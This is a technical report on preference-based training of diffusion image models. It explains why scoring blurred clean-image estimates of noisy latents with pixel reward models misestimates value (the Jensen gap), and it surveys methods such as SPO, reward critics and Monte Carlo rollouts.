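# Scoring noisy latents or decoded images: the mismatch between policy and reward in diffusion model alignment

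## How diffusion models are trained on human preferences

A diffusion model makes an image or a video by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of several dozen steps. Developers now commonly add a second stage of training, in which a reward model (a network that predicts how much people will like a picture) scores the output and the diffusion model is adjusted to produce higher-scoring output. The diffusion model works on noisy, half-finished arrays of numbers, but the reward model was trained on finished pictures. Halfway through generating an image for the prompt "a cup left of an umbrella", the positions of the two objects may be largely settled, while the decoded image that the reward model would have to score is still blurred.

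### Latents, noise and denoising

Most current image generators are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation, because training on pixels took hundreds of GPU-days and much of that computation went into detail too fine to notice. The method first trains an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels in a single pass. The autoencoder is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which a mild penalty keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution. The diffusion model then learns to generate latents while the autoencoder stays frozen.

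In Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the latent has 16 channels and is eight times smaller than the image along each side. The autoencoder therefore compresses a 512-by-512 image from about 786,000 numbers to about 65,500, losing some detail. According to *SDXL* (2023), which describes an earlier Stable Diffusion model, the diffusion model does most of the semantic composition and the autoencoder mainly affects fine local detail.

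Write z_0 for a finished latent and ε for Gaussian noise of the same shape. A noisy latent at noise level t is then

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε,

so that t = 0 is clean and t = 1 is pure noise. Older diffusion models weight the two terms so that the squares of the weights add up to one, and usually count timesteps from 0 to 1000.

The large denoising network, or backbone, takes z_t, t and the prompt c, and predicts the velocity v = ε − z_0, which points from the clean latent towards the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity, lowering t until t reaches zero. The decoder runs only after the last step. Since z_t − t v equals z_0 when v is exact, subtracting t v from z_t at any step gives an estimate of the finished latent, called the clean-image estimate. Most attempts to score a half-finished sample with an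 image reward model start by decoding this estimate.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes denoising as a reinforcement learning problem in which the diffusion model is the policy. The state consists of the noisy latent z_t, the timestep t and the conditioning c. In this report, the action is the network's prediction, which the sampler turns into the next, slightly cleaner latent; Black and colleagues define the action as that next latent itself. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the decoder produces an image and a scorer rates it.

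Nobody can compute the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a whole image, but when the sampler adds a little randomness at each step, every step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known formula. Rectified-flow models, which follow the straight-line path above, normally add no randomness after drawing the initial noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces their deterministic equation with a stochastic one that keeps the same distribution of z_t at each noise level. *DanceGRPO* (2025) makes the same kind of conversion.

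The reward is a single score given at the end of the whole denoising sequence. An image with the right layout but mangled hands gets a middling score, which doesn't show that the early steps, which fix the layout, went well. Working out which steps earned the reward is called the credit-assignment problem. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as severe in diffusion models. It is also one of the main themes of *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey that counts more than 200 papers following Flow-GRPO.

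### Where the reward comes from

Pixel reward models learn from pairs. People see two images made for the same prompt and pick one, and the network learns a score r that makes their choices probable. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores one point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training minimises the negative log probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only score differences, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt does not change these probabilities.

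Four such models recur in this literature. The older ones are built on CLIP and BLIP, which learned from images with captions. Qwen2-VL is a larger vision-language model. The figures for the training data come from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward model | Underlying network | Human comparisons | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 137,000 | Hired annotators |
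| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | 584,000 | Users of an image generator |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,000 | Hired annotators |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | Hired annotators and Midjourney users |

Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model ranks the preferred image higher. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported 65.1% for its model, against 54.8% for plain CLIP similarity. Researchers labelling the same kind of pairs agreed with one another only 71.2% of the time, so the model's accuracy is fairly close to the level of human agreement. HPSv3 reaches 76.9% on its own test set, but its data have stricter agreement among annotators, so the two models' percentages are not directly comparable. HPSv3 also predicts a spread for each image's score, which lets training discount doubtful labels.

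All of these labels are for finished images. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that annotators cannot mark a preference correctly until an image is completely denoised, and that this is a problem for any method that requires judgments of noisy intermediate latents.

Rule-based rewards check whether an image meets specific requirements in the prompt, rather than predicting how much people will like it. GenEval, a benchmark of short compositional prompts, uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present in the right number, colour and position. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) uses a version of GenEval as a training reward that gives partial credit. A counting prompt scores 1 − |N_made − N_asked| / N_asked, so three apples instead of four score 0.75. Flow-GRPO's text-rendering reward reads the text in the image and subtracts from 1 the share of characters that need correcting.

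Rule-based rewards can also be wrong. Zhang and Liu (2026) found in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which GenEval's detector labels "teddy bear", so the image fails. A detector, like a preference model, is also designed for finished images.

### Which methods need a score before the end

Surveys tend to sort training methods by the source of the signal. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, separates learned rewards, direct use of preference pairs, and rule-based checks. For understanding the mismatch between policy and reward, it is more useful to sort methods by whether they ever have to score an unfinished sample.

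Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), the 2023 algorithm of Black and colleagues, does not. It generates an image, scores it, and changes the network along

Σ_t ∇ log p(next latent | z_t, c) · r(image, c),

which multiplies every step by the same final reward. Steps on the way to a good image become more likely, whether or not they helped.

Current methods that build on this approach, such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, are group-relative. They generate several images for one prompt and replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by a standard deviation. If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best has an advantage of about +1.34 and the worst −1.34. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies as a limitation that the advantage is the same at every step. *CANDOR* (2026)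 observes that, with this advantage, a reward matters only through how it compares samples of the same prompt. The constant that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined therefore has no effect on this training.

Spreading the reward evenly over all denoising steps is crude, but it works. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% and its text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Zhang and Liu analysed the GenEval gain by letting the original model try each prompt many times. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the trained model mostly does reliably what the original managed within 4 to 10 attempts. For spatial relations, however, the share of correct samples rose from 16% to 94%, and 128 attempts by the original model did not match one by the trained model. Early steps largely determine layout, so an evenly spread reward can evidently teach those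 steps too. The case for scoring noisy latents therefore depends on whether it teaches them faster, with less compute or better.

Diffusion-DPO, from 2023–2024, needs no reward model at all. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method from language models which, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, avoids the instability and expense of a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Training starts from a human-labelled pair and takes noisy versions of the winner and the loser. Let Δ be the logarithm of how much more probable the model in training makes a denoising step than a frozen copy of the original does. The loss is

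−log σ(β (Δ_winner − Δ_loser)),

with β setting how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. This is Bradley–Terry again, with Δ in place of the reward. The label belongs to the finished pair, and the method applies it at every noise level. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), the work that introduced latent preference optimisation, objects that the better finished image need not come from the better half-finished one.

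Reward backpropagation passes gradients from the score back through the reward model and the decoder into the denoising steps, so it cannot use rewards without usable gradients, such as GenEval's counts. An early version, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) by Xu and colleagues, scores unfinished samples, but only late in denoising. It stops at a random point between the 30th and 40th of 40 steps, estimates the clean image directly, decodes the estimate and scores the result. Xu and colleagues chose that window because good and bad samples were hard to tell apart by score at earlier steps.

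Other methods need a score for z_t throughout generation, or for most of it:

- Step-level preference methods, beginning with Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO) in 2024, draw several candidates for the next latent from the same starting point and train the model towards the better one. They need a step-level preference, a judgment of which of two noisy latents at the same step is better.
- Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from an intermediate state, and reward each step according to how it changes the outlook.
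- Inference-time steering leaves the diffusion model's weights alone. During generation it nudges z_t in the direction that raises a score, or drops weak candidates and copies strong ones.

Branching methods get around the requirement by completing several images from one intermediate latent and comparing the finished results, but this takes extra sampling.

### Three separate gaps

There are at least three mismatches between the reward model and the diffusion model, although papers on this subject often describe only one. Fixing one can leave the others in place.

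The policy works in a compressed latent space, while the reward model works on pixels. For a finished sample, one pass through the decoder produces the kind of image the reward model was trained on, so the mismatch mostly adds time and memory. It matters more when gradients have to pass back through the decoder, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) singles out reward-gradient methods for that reason. Ordinary diffusion training has a related problem. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) attributes a loss of detail in generated images to training the diffusion model without reference to the decoder.

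At high noise, the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image is blurry, and decoding it produces an image unlike any in the reward model's training data. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) makes this point about scorers built on CLIP and BLIP. A diffusion model that worked directly on pixels, without a decoder, would have the same problem. One remedy is to train the scorer on noisy inputs.

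Training requires an estimate of the final reward expected when the policy denoises a noisy latent z_t. This is the latent's value function, and it depends on the policy as well as the latent. At t = 1 the latent is pure noise, but its expected reward is still well defined. On the spatial prompts that Zhang and Liu tested, the average chance of success from pure noise was 16% before training and 94% after it. The noise seeds were the same, so only the policy had changed. Even a perfect judge of blurry pictures could not estimate this value from the latent without some knowledge of the policy, learned or assumed.

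Existing remedies address some of these gaps better than others. The reward model of Liu and colleagues takes latents as input and tolerates noise, but it is mainly meant to rate finished samples. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* argues for latent preference optimisation by listing three faults of pixel reward models: they require a long process of denoising and decoding, their scores are unreliable at high noise, and they are insensitive to the timestep. None of these faults concerns what the policy will do next. A critic trained on final rewards does address this, and it can still take decoded images as input, as earlier diffusion critics did.

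## Why the score of a decoded half-finished image can mislead

The right score for a half-finished sample is its value function. Write r(z_0) for the reward of the image decoded from a finished latent z_0, leaving the prompt out of the notation. Then

V(z_t) = E[r(z_0) | z_t],

the average reward over all the finished latents that z_t can still become, weighted by how likely each one is. If half of the endings earn 0 and half earn 2, the latent has a value of 1. Many methods estimate this number from a single decoded image.

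### Average reward and soft value

The theory of reward training often calls for a slightly different average. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, because a model that only maximises the score can end up producing odd pictures that happen to score well. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With p for the original model and p_θ for the model in training, the objective is

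E[r(z_0)] − KL(p_θ ‖ p), with the average taken over samples from p_θ.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) shows that the objective equals log Z − KL(p_θ ‖ p*), where p*(z_0) = p(z_0) exp(r(z_0)) / Z and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training cannot change log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is p*, the original model with each image's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward and then rescaled.

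A diffusion model has to reach p* by way of noisy latents. Under p*, a noisy latent becomes more probable in proportion to the average of exp(r) over its endings. The logarithm of that average is the soft value function:

V_soft(z_t) = log E[exp(r(z_0)) | z_t].

At each denoising step, the optimal policy multiplies the original model's probability for each possible next latent by the exponential of that latent's soft value, then normalises the results. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) calls this the soft optimal policy.

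The latent whose final images have a reward of 0 or 2 has a soft value of log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43, and an average reward of 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to move to this latent or to one whose final image is certain to have a reward of 1. The average rewards are equal, but the optimal policy moves to the uncertain latent about 61% of the time because later steps can still raise the probability of the image with reward 2.

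The soft value is never lower than the plain average, and the two are equal when all endings earn the same reward. For small rewards, the difference is roughly half the variance of the reward, which here would give a soft value of 1.5 instead of the exact 1.43. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) defines the soft value with a weight λ, as (1/λ) log E[exp(λr)]. It is close to the plain average when λ is small and to the reward of the best ending when λ is large.

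Most practical methods estimate the plain average, which can itself cause over-optimisation. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solved a simple case exactly. The original model's samples are normally distributed, the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point, and the sampler steers each noisy latent using one randomly drawn ending per step. As the steps shrink, this amounts to following the gradient of the plain average reward. When λ times the variance of the samples equals 1, the correct p* has its mean two thirds of the way to the target and a third of the original variance. Steering by the plain average instead moves the mean about 8% past the target and leaves 14% of the original variance. The reward in this example is exact, so the over-optimisation comes entirely from how the sampler uses it.

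### How the usual shortcut works

Nobody can compute V(z_t) exactly for a real image model. Finishing the image many times from the same z_t and averaging the rewards (Monte Carlo rollouts) gives an estimate, but each completion needs its own run of denoising steps. The common shortcut needs only one image:

1. Run the denoising network on z_t to get the velocity v.
2. Form the clean-image estimate, ẑ_0 = z_t − t v.
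3. Decode ẑ_0 into pixels.
4. Give the decoded image and the prompt to a pixel reward model.

Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity. Their estimate of the clean latent is ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a, where a is the square of the clean latent's weight in z_t. Many papers call either version the Tweedie estimate, after the statistical formula behind it. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), which scores such estimates during training, describes the one-step estimate as requiring essentially no extra computation, because the sampler has already run the network on z_t. Decoding and scoring the estimate still require extra computation.

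The estimate is blurry because the network is trained to minimize squared error. Its input is z_t and its target is ε − z_0, but many combinations of a clean latent and noise produce the same z_t, and z_t alone doesn't reveal which one was used. The squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average of ε − z_0 over all these combinations. Subtracting t times this average from z_t leaves the average of z_0, so an ideal network gives ẑ_0 = E[z_0 | z_t], the mean of all the possible clean latents. If the prompt is "a cup left of an umbrella" and the cup could still appear in a dozen places, the estimate contains a faint cup in each.

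Real samplers depart from this ideal. Most use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiments in *VaLoP*, Kim (2026) multiplies that difference by 4.5. The resulting estimate need not be the average of any set of endings. If it were an exact average, changing the first number in z_t would affect the second number in ẑ_0 as much as changing the second number in z_t would affect the first number in ẑ_0, and the same would hold for every other pair. Kim found that guided Stable Diffusion 3.5 strongly violates this symmetry.

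### The Jensen gap

Even with an ideal network, the shortcut computes r(E[z_0 | z_t]), while the value function is E[r(z_0) | z_t]. In the words of *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026), it takes the cost of the mean instead of the mean of the cost. The difference,

E[r(z_0) | z_t] − r(E[z_0 | z_t]),

is the Jensen gap. It is zero when the reward is linear, meaning that the reward of an average always equals the average of the rewards. For a smooth reward, *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) shows that the gap is at most half the reward's largest curvature times the total variance of the endings. It can therefore be large only when the endings differ and the reward bends between them.

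Jain and colleagues point out that many steering and search methods first approximate the soft value with the plain average reward, then approximate that average with the reward of the estimate. The Jensen gap is the error in the second approximation.

A one-number example shows its size. Let z_0 be drawn from a standard normal distribution and let r(z) = z². Given z_t, the possible values of z_0 are again normally distributed, with

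mean (1 − t) z_t / ((1 − t)² + t²) and variance t² / ((1 − t)² + t²).

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The shortcut gives only the square of the average, so the Jensen gap is exactly the variance. For a latent with z_t = 1, the figures are:

| Noise level t | Clean-image estimate | Score of the estimate | True average reward | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
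| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 0.06 |

At t = 0.8 the shortcut misses more than nine tenths of the reward, and at t = 0.2 it misses about 4%.

These figures assume a sampler that adds enough randomness for z_t to reach every ending compatible with it. A deterministic sampler takes each noisy latent to only one ending. *TDM-R1* (2026) uses a deterministic few-step sampler for this reason, so the reward of the finished image is also the exact value of every latent on the way to it. The clean-image estimate is still wrong, because it is not the ending the sampler reaches. In the example at t = 0.8, a deterministic sampler would take z_t = 1 to z_0 = 1.21, according to formulas in Kim's appendix. That ending has a reward of 1.47, whereas the estimate of 0.29 has a reward of 0.09.

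### When the gap changes the ranking

An error this large can be harmless if it is the same for every latent being compared. In the example above, the gap depends on t but not on z_t, so all latents at the same noise level lose the same amount of score and their ranking doesn't change. A method that picks the better of two latents at the same step would still choose correctly. Group-relative training, which subtracts the group's mean, would also be unaffected if it compared estimates at the same step.

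Comparisons between noise levels are less safe. Averaged over all latents in the example, the true expected reward is 1 at every noise level, but the average score of the estimate rises from 0.06 at t = 0.8 to 0.94 at t = 0.2. A method that rewards each step for the rise in this score would give, on average, a reward of 0.88 just because the estimate gets less blurry. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* bases its training signal on step-by-step gains and reports that early steps show larger ones. It attributes this to decisions about composition, which it says drive most of the improvement. That may well be right, but some of the gain could also come from a shrinking Jensen gap. Comparing each sample's gain with the gains of other samples at the same step would remove the part of the gain that they all share.

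Scoring the clean-image estimate can rank two latents at the same noise level in the wrong order when the gap between score and value differs between them. Suppose the prompt asks for a mug on a table. Latent A is certain to become a mediocre picture with a reward of 0.5, so its estimate is already sharp and scores 0.5. Latent B will become one of two good pictures, with the mug on the left or on the right, and each has a reward of 0.8. Its estimate is an average of the two, with a faint mug on each side, and scores 0.2. The estimates therefore rank A first, although B's value is 0.8 and A's is 0.5. The soft values are the same, because all the pictures a given latent can become have the same reward.

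A step-level preference method would label A the winner and train the model towards it. A method that drops weak candidates during generation would discard B. If this happened often, training would favour latents that settle early on one picture, whether or not the picture was good.

The decoded image can also score higher than the final images would. If the prompt is "a grey cat" and a latent will become either a black cat or a white one, the decoded average may look roughly grey and score well, although neither final image would match the prompt.

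How often such reversals happen depends on which latents a method compares. Candidates drawn from the same previous latent differ by only one step of noise, so their possible final images overlap heavily and most of the error in their scores should cancel. But their values are also close, so a small remaining error can still reverse their ranking.

Steering needs the gradient of the value function, which says how to change z_t to raise the expected reward. Kim shows that for the standard noising process this gradient is

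∇V(z_t) = ((1 − t) / t²) · Cov(z_0, r(z_0) | z_t).

The covariance points towards the endings with above-average reward. Differentiating the shortcut gives the same formula, but with the reward replaced by a straight-line approximation around the clean-image estimate. This approximation works if the reward rises steadily in one direction, but it fails for latent B, whose good endings lie on opposite sides of the blurry average, because a straight line cannot be higher on both sides than in the middle.

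Kim tested the effect on a real model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 16 noisy latents in each of four noise bands. He moved each latent slightly in the direction given by the shortcut, completed the image eight times and measured the change in its HPSv2 score. The score rose less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. The exact gradient is unknown for a model of this size, and a small change to a very noisy latent may affect the final image less anyway, so the Jensen gap may explain only part of the difference.

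### Errors that do not come from averaging

The examples so far assume that the reward model scores a blurry picture as accurately as a sharp one, but it was trained only on finished images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports that early estimates often lie far outside the data distribution. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) reports that standard reward models rank early estimates inconsistently with the finished images.

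It is hard to predict whether such scores will be too high or too low. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that training on HPSv2.1 can make a model produce overly smooth, glossy pictures that people would rate less highly than HPSv2.1 does. A reward model with that bias might also score some blurry estimates too highly.

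Training the reward model on blurry images can fix this problem, but whether it also removes the Jensen gap depends on the labels. If the labels rate how good the blurry image looks, the gap remains, because careful human raters would also mark down latent B for its two half-visible mugs. If each label is instead the sample's final reward, the model learns the average final reward of samples that look like this one. It then estimates the value function directly, as accurately as the blurry image allows, instead of rating the blurry image itself.

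Whether a flaw in the decoded image matters also depends on the noise level. Soft edges are normal at t = 0.8 but a defect at t = 0.05, because by then little denoising remains to sharpen them. The same decoded picture can therefore lead to a good final image from one step and a poor one from another. Most pixel reward models do not take t as an input, so they give the picture the same score at both steps. Adding t as an input helps if the training data also cover the different noise levels. SPO's step-aware preference model is an early example of this approach.

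The score of a decoded estimate can also mislead when the reward is a yes-or-no check. Suppose the prompt asks for four apples, and an image earns 1 if it has exactly four and 0 otherwise. If two noisy latents have a 60% and a 30% chance of producing a correct image, their values are 0.6 and 0.3. At high noise, an object detector may find no apples in either decoded estimate, so both score 0. A few steps later, one score may jump to 1. Liang and colleagues describe value estimates based on reconstructed images as brittle for structured or discrete rewards. A more accurate detector would not help much, because the blur may contain no separate apples to count.

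Yes-or-no rewards also give steering no gradient to follow, since a small change to the picture almost never changes the answer. Dandapanthula and Boffi proved this for a model with two equally likely clusters of outputs, one of which incurs a penalty. When λ times the penalty is 3, the correct p* puts about 95% of samples in the good cluster. Steering by the reward's gradient leaves the share at 50%, however many endings the sampler draws at each step. Generating four complete samples and keeping the best raises it to about 94%. The value function still changes smoothly with z_t, because the chance of ending in the good cluster does, so a network that predicts that chance can supply a useful gradient.

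The denoising network can also make mistakes. Jain and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions and found that its clean-image estimates were fairly accurate near the end of denoising but essentially random at the noisiest of the 100 steps. An ideal network given pure noise would return the mean of the data every time, so averaging alone does not explain the randomness. A likely reason is the division by √a in the older formula. When √a is 0.1, any error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the estimate. Changing the reward model would not correct these errors. The velocity formula has no such division, so newer models should be less affected.

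Finally, steering with the shortcut is slow and uses a lot of memory, because gradients have to pass back through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising network at every guided step. In Kim's tests, steering one 1024-by-1024 image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way took 54.5 seconds and 43.9 GB of memory on an H100 GPU. With the same published code and a scorer that takes the noisy latent directly, steering took 19.0 seconds and 28.2 GB. A smaller pixel reward model would save some time and memory, but gradients would still have to pass through the decoder and the denoising network.

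### How far the shortcut can be trusted

Some evidence supports scoring decoded half-finished images. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) shows decoded estimates from three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds that layout and objects appear very early in denoising. An ordinary reward model can therefore use these estimates to compare candidates on composition before the details appear.

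*Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) measured how well early scores predict final ones over 1,000 training prompts. The estimate at the second of four scored steps correlated at 0.68 with the final PickScore and 0.72 with the final CLIP score. At the third step, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.88. If the scores were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.68 would mean that early and final scores put about 74% of image pairs in the same order, and 0.88 would mean about 84%.

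Those percentages may be too optimistic for training. Some prompts get high scores whatever the model draws, which raises a correlation computed across prompts, but step-level and group-relative methods compare samples of the same prompt. The paper also gives no correlation for the first step, where the blur is worst. Its result is compatible with the inconsistent early rankings in *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* if the ranking of samples becomes clearer as the noise falls.

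Steering with the shortcut also works to a degree. In Kim's experiments, steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium toward a higher HPSv2 score raised that score from 0.286 to 0.361, and PickScore and ImageReward rose as well. On FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, HPSv2 rose from 0.298 to 0.320, but ImageReward fell from 0.995 to 0.922 and a separate aesthetic score fell from 5.73 to 5.44. The shortcut carries some information about the final reward, but a higher target score does not guarantee a better picture.

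The shortcut is most justified near t = 0, where the possible endings are almost identical, the decoded estimate is sharp, and the reward is close to linear over the small differences that remain. In the one-number example, the gap at t = 0.1 is only about 0.01. Some methods therefore avoid the noisiest timesteps. ReFL scores estimates only in the last quarter of denoising, and SPO, according to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, leaves out timesteps above 750 of 1,000 because its preference model is inaccurate there. The safe range also depends on what the reward measures, because an estimate may show the positions of the cup and the umbrella long before it contains readable lettering.

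Methods that score only finished images, such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO, avoid the Jensen gap because they already have z_0, so there is nothing to average over.

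## Methods that keep scoring decoded images

Pixel reward models are trained on many human judgments of decoded images, so they are probably the most accurate automatic way to score finished images, even though they make errors on half-finished samples.

One pixel reward model can also score images from every generator. A network built for the 16-channel latents of Stable Diffusion 3 cannot process latents from a different autoencoder, but both decoders produce ordinary images. In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue against training a separate critic because it requires more training resources and adapts poorly to other tasks. Several methods therefore keep the pixel reward model and change the image it receives or how training uses its score.

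### Adapting the reward model to blur

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, retrain PickScore on blurry pictures. Their method, SPO, first produces a step-aware preference model:

1. Take a human-labelled pair of finished images.
2. Pick a random timestep and add the same noise to both images.
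3. Compute the clean-image estimate for each.
4. Give the model both estimates, the prompt and the timestep, and train it to pick the image that people preferred.

Small added layers use the timestep to rescale and shift the network's internal features. They have no effect when training starts, so the network initially behaves exactly like PickScore.

Since the labels describe the finished images, this should in principle reduce both the Jensen gap and the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The model still learns nothing about the policy, because the training images come from a variety of other generators. Liang and colleagues also assume that adding noise preserves the order of a pair. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) shows intermediate samples ranked in a different order from their final images, under both ImageReward and an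 aesthetic score. Scoring errors on noisy inputs could explain some of those reversals.

SPO then trains the diffusion model. At each step it draws four candidates for the next latent from the same z_t and scores their estimates. The best candidate becomes the winner w and the worst the loser l, and generation continues from one of the four at random. The loss is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(p_θ(w | z_t, c) / p_ref(w | z_t, c)) − β log(p_θ(l | z_t, c) / p_ref(l | z_t, c)))],

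where p_θ is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen copy of the original and β is 10. The average runs over prompts, starting noise, candidate pairs and timesteps up to 750 of 1,000. (The printed formula gives a different upper limit, but the experiments use 750.)

The loss has a simple meaning when both models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance s². Let μ_θ and μ_ref be the average next latents of the two models. Because w and l share the same z_t, most terms cancel and the expression inside σ becomes

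β (w − l) · (μ_θ − μ_ref) / s².

Training therefore moves the average next latent in the direction from the loser to the winner. Diffusion-DPO compares latents from two separate images, so the same terms do not cancel there.

Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 show how much the adaptation matters:

| Training setup | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.53 | −0.163 |
| Ordinary PickScore as the judge | 20.28 | −0.298 |
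| Adapted model without the timestep | 21.19 | 0.137 |
| Full SPO, timesteps 0–750 | 21.43 | 0.171 |
| Full SPO, timesteps 0–1,000 | 19.77 | −0.453 |

Training with ordinary PickScore as the judge lowered the PickScore of the finished images. Adding the timestep as an input helped a little. Including the noisiest quarter of the timesteps did more harm than leaving the judge unadapted, so retraining on blur evidently did not make the judge reliable at high noise.

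Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SPO took 80 GPU-hours, including the preference model, compared with 384 for Diffusion-DPO. But SPO needs a separate clean-image estimate for each candidate, and it does not train the steps that determine most of the layout. On SDXL, it raised the GenEval score from 53.4% to 55.2%, whereas Diffusion-DPO reached 59.6%. Liang and colleagues designed SPO to improve fine detail and say that it offers limited help with following the prompt.

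### Correcting the score with a critic

Instead of teaching the reward model to read blur, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Score as Action*, train a second network to correct its score. The result is a pixel-space critic, which predicts the final reward from decoded pictures. In the notation used here, it estimates

V(z_t) ≈ cos(πt/2) · r(ẑ_0) + sin(πt/2) · F(z_t, t, c).

The first term is the ImageReward score of the decoded clean-image estimate. F is a partly retrained copy of ImageReward's network that takes the decoded noisy latent as input. At t = 0, the critic's output equals the reward of the finished image. As the noise rises, the output depends more on F, and at t = 1 it does not depend on the estimate at all.

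Zhao and colleagues train F to minimise the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the outcome of complete generations. F can therefore learn to correct for the Jensen gap, for ImageReward's errors on blurry pictures and for what the policy tends to do next. The target also includes a small penalty for departing from the original model.

Scoring the clean-image estimate instead of the decoded noisy latent reduced the critic's mean squared error from 2.63 to 0.67, and adding the sine weighting described above reduced it to 0.29. At that error, the critic's predictions are typically off by about 0.54 points on a scale from roughly −2 to 2. Some of this error is unavoidable because the critic predicts an average, while each training target is a single random outcome.

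Replacing F's noisy input with the clean-image estimate barely changed the error, from 0.67 to 0.66, in a comparison with the earlier weighting. For the noisiest latents, the critic therefore depends mainly on a network that was trained on ordinary images and has to find the layout in decoded noise. Each prediction also needs a denoising pass, decoding and two passes through ImageReward-sized networks, and the critic has to stay accurate as training changes the policy.

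### Finishing the image before scoring it

Monte Carlo rollouts average the scores of several completions from the same z_t, which avoids scoring blurry images. If the rollouts use the current policy and its usual sampler, the estimate has no Jensen gap and the reward model scores only the kind of image it was built for.

The remaining error comes from using few samples. In the earlier apple example, the two latents had a 60% and a 30% chance of producing the right number of apples. With eight completions each, their counts of correct images would tie or come out in the wrong order about 16% of the time. If the sampler has 30 steps left, those 16 completions take 480 denoising passes. Ordinary group-relative training already takes a lot of compute because, as *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* points out, every reward requires a complete run of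 the sampler.

Rollouts can estimate the soft value too. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the average of exp(r) over N completions. According to *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion* (2026), this estimate is common in steering discrete diffusion models, which generate symbols such as words instead of continuous numbers. The estimate is too low on average when N is small. For a latent whose completions earn 0 or 2 with equal probability, the true soft value is 1.43, but the estimate averages 1.34 with four completions and 1 with one.

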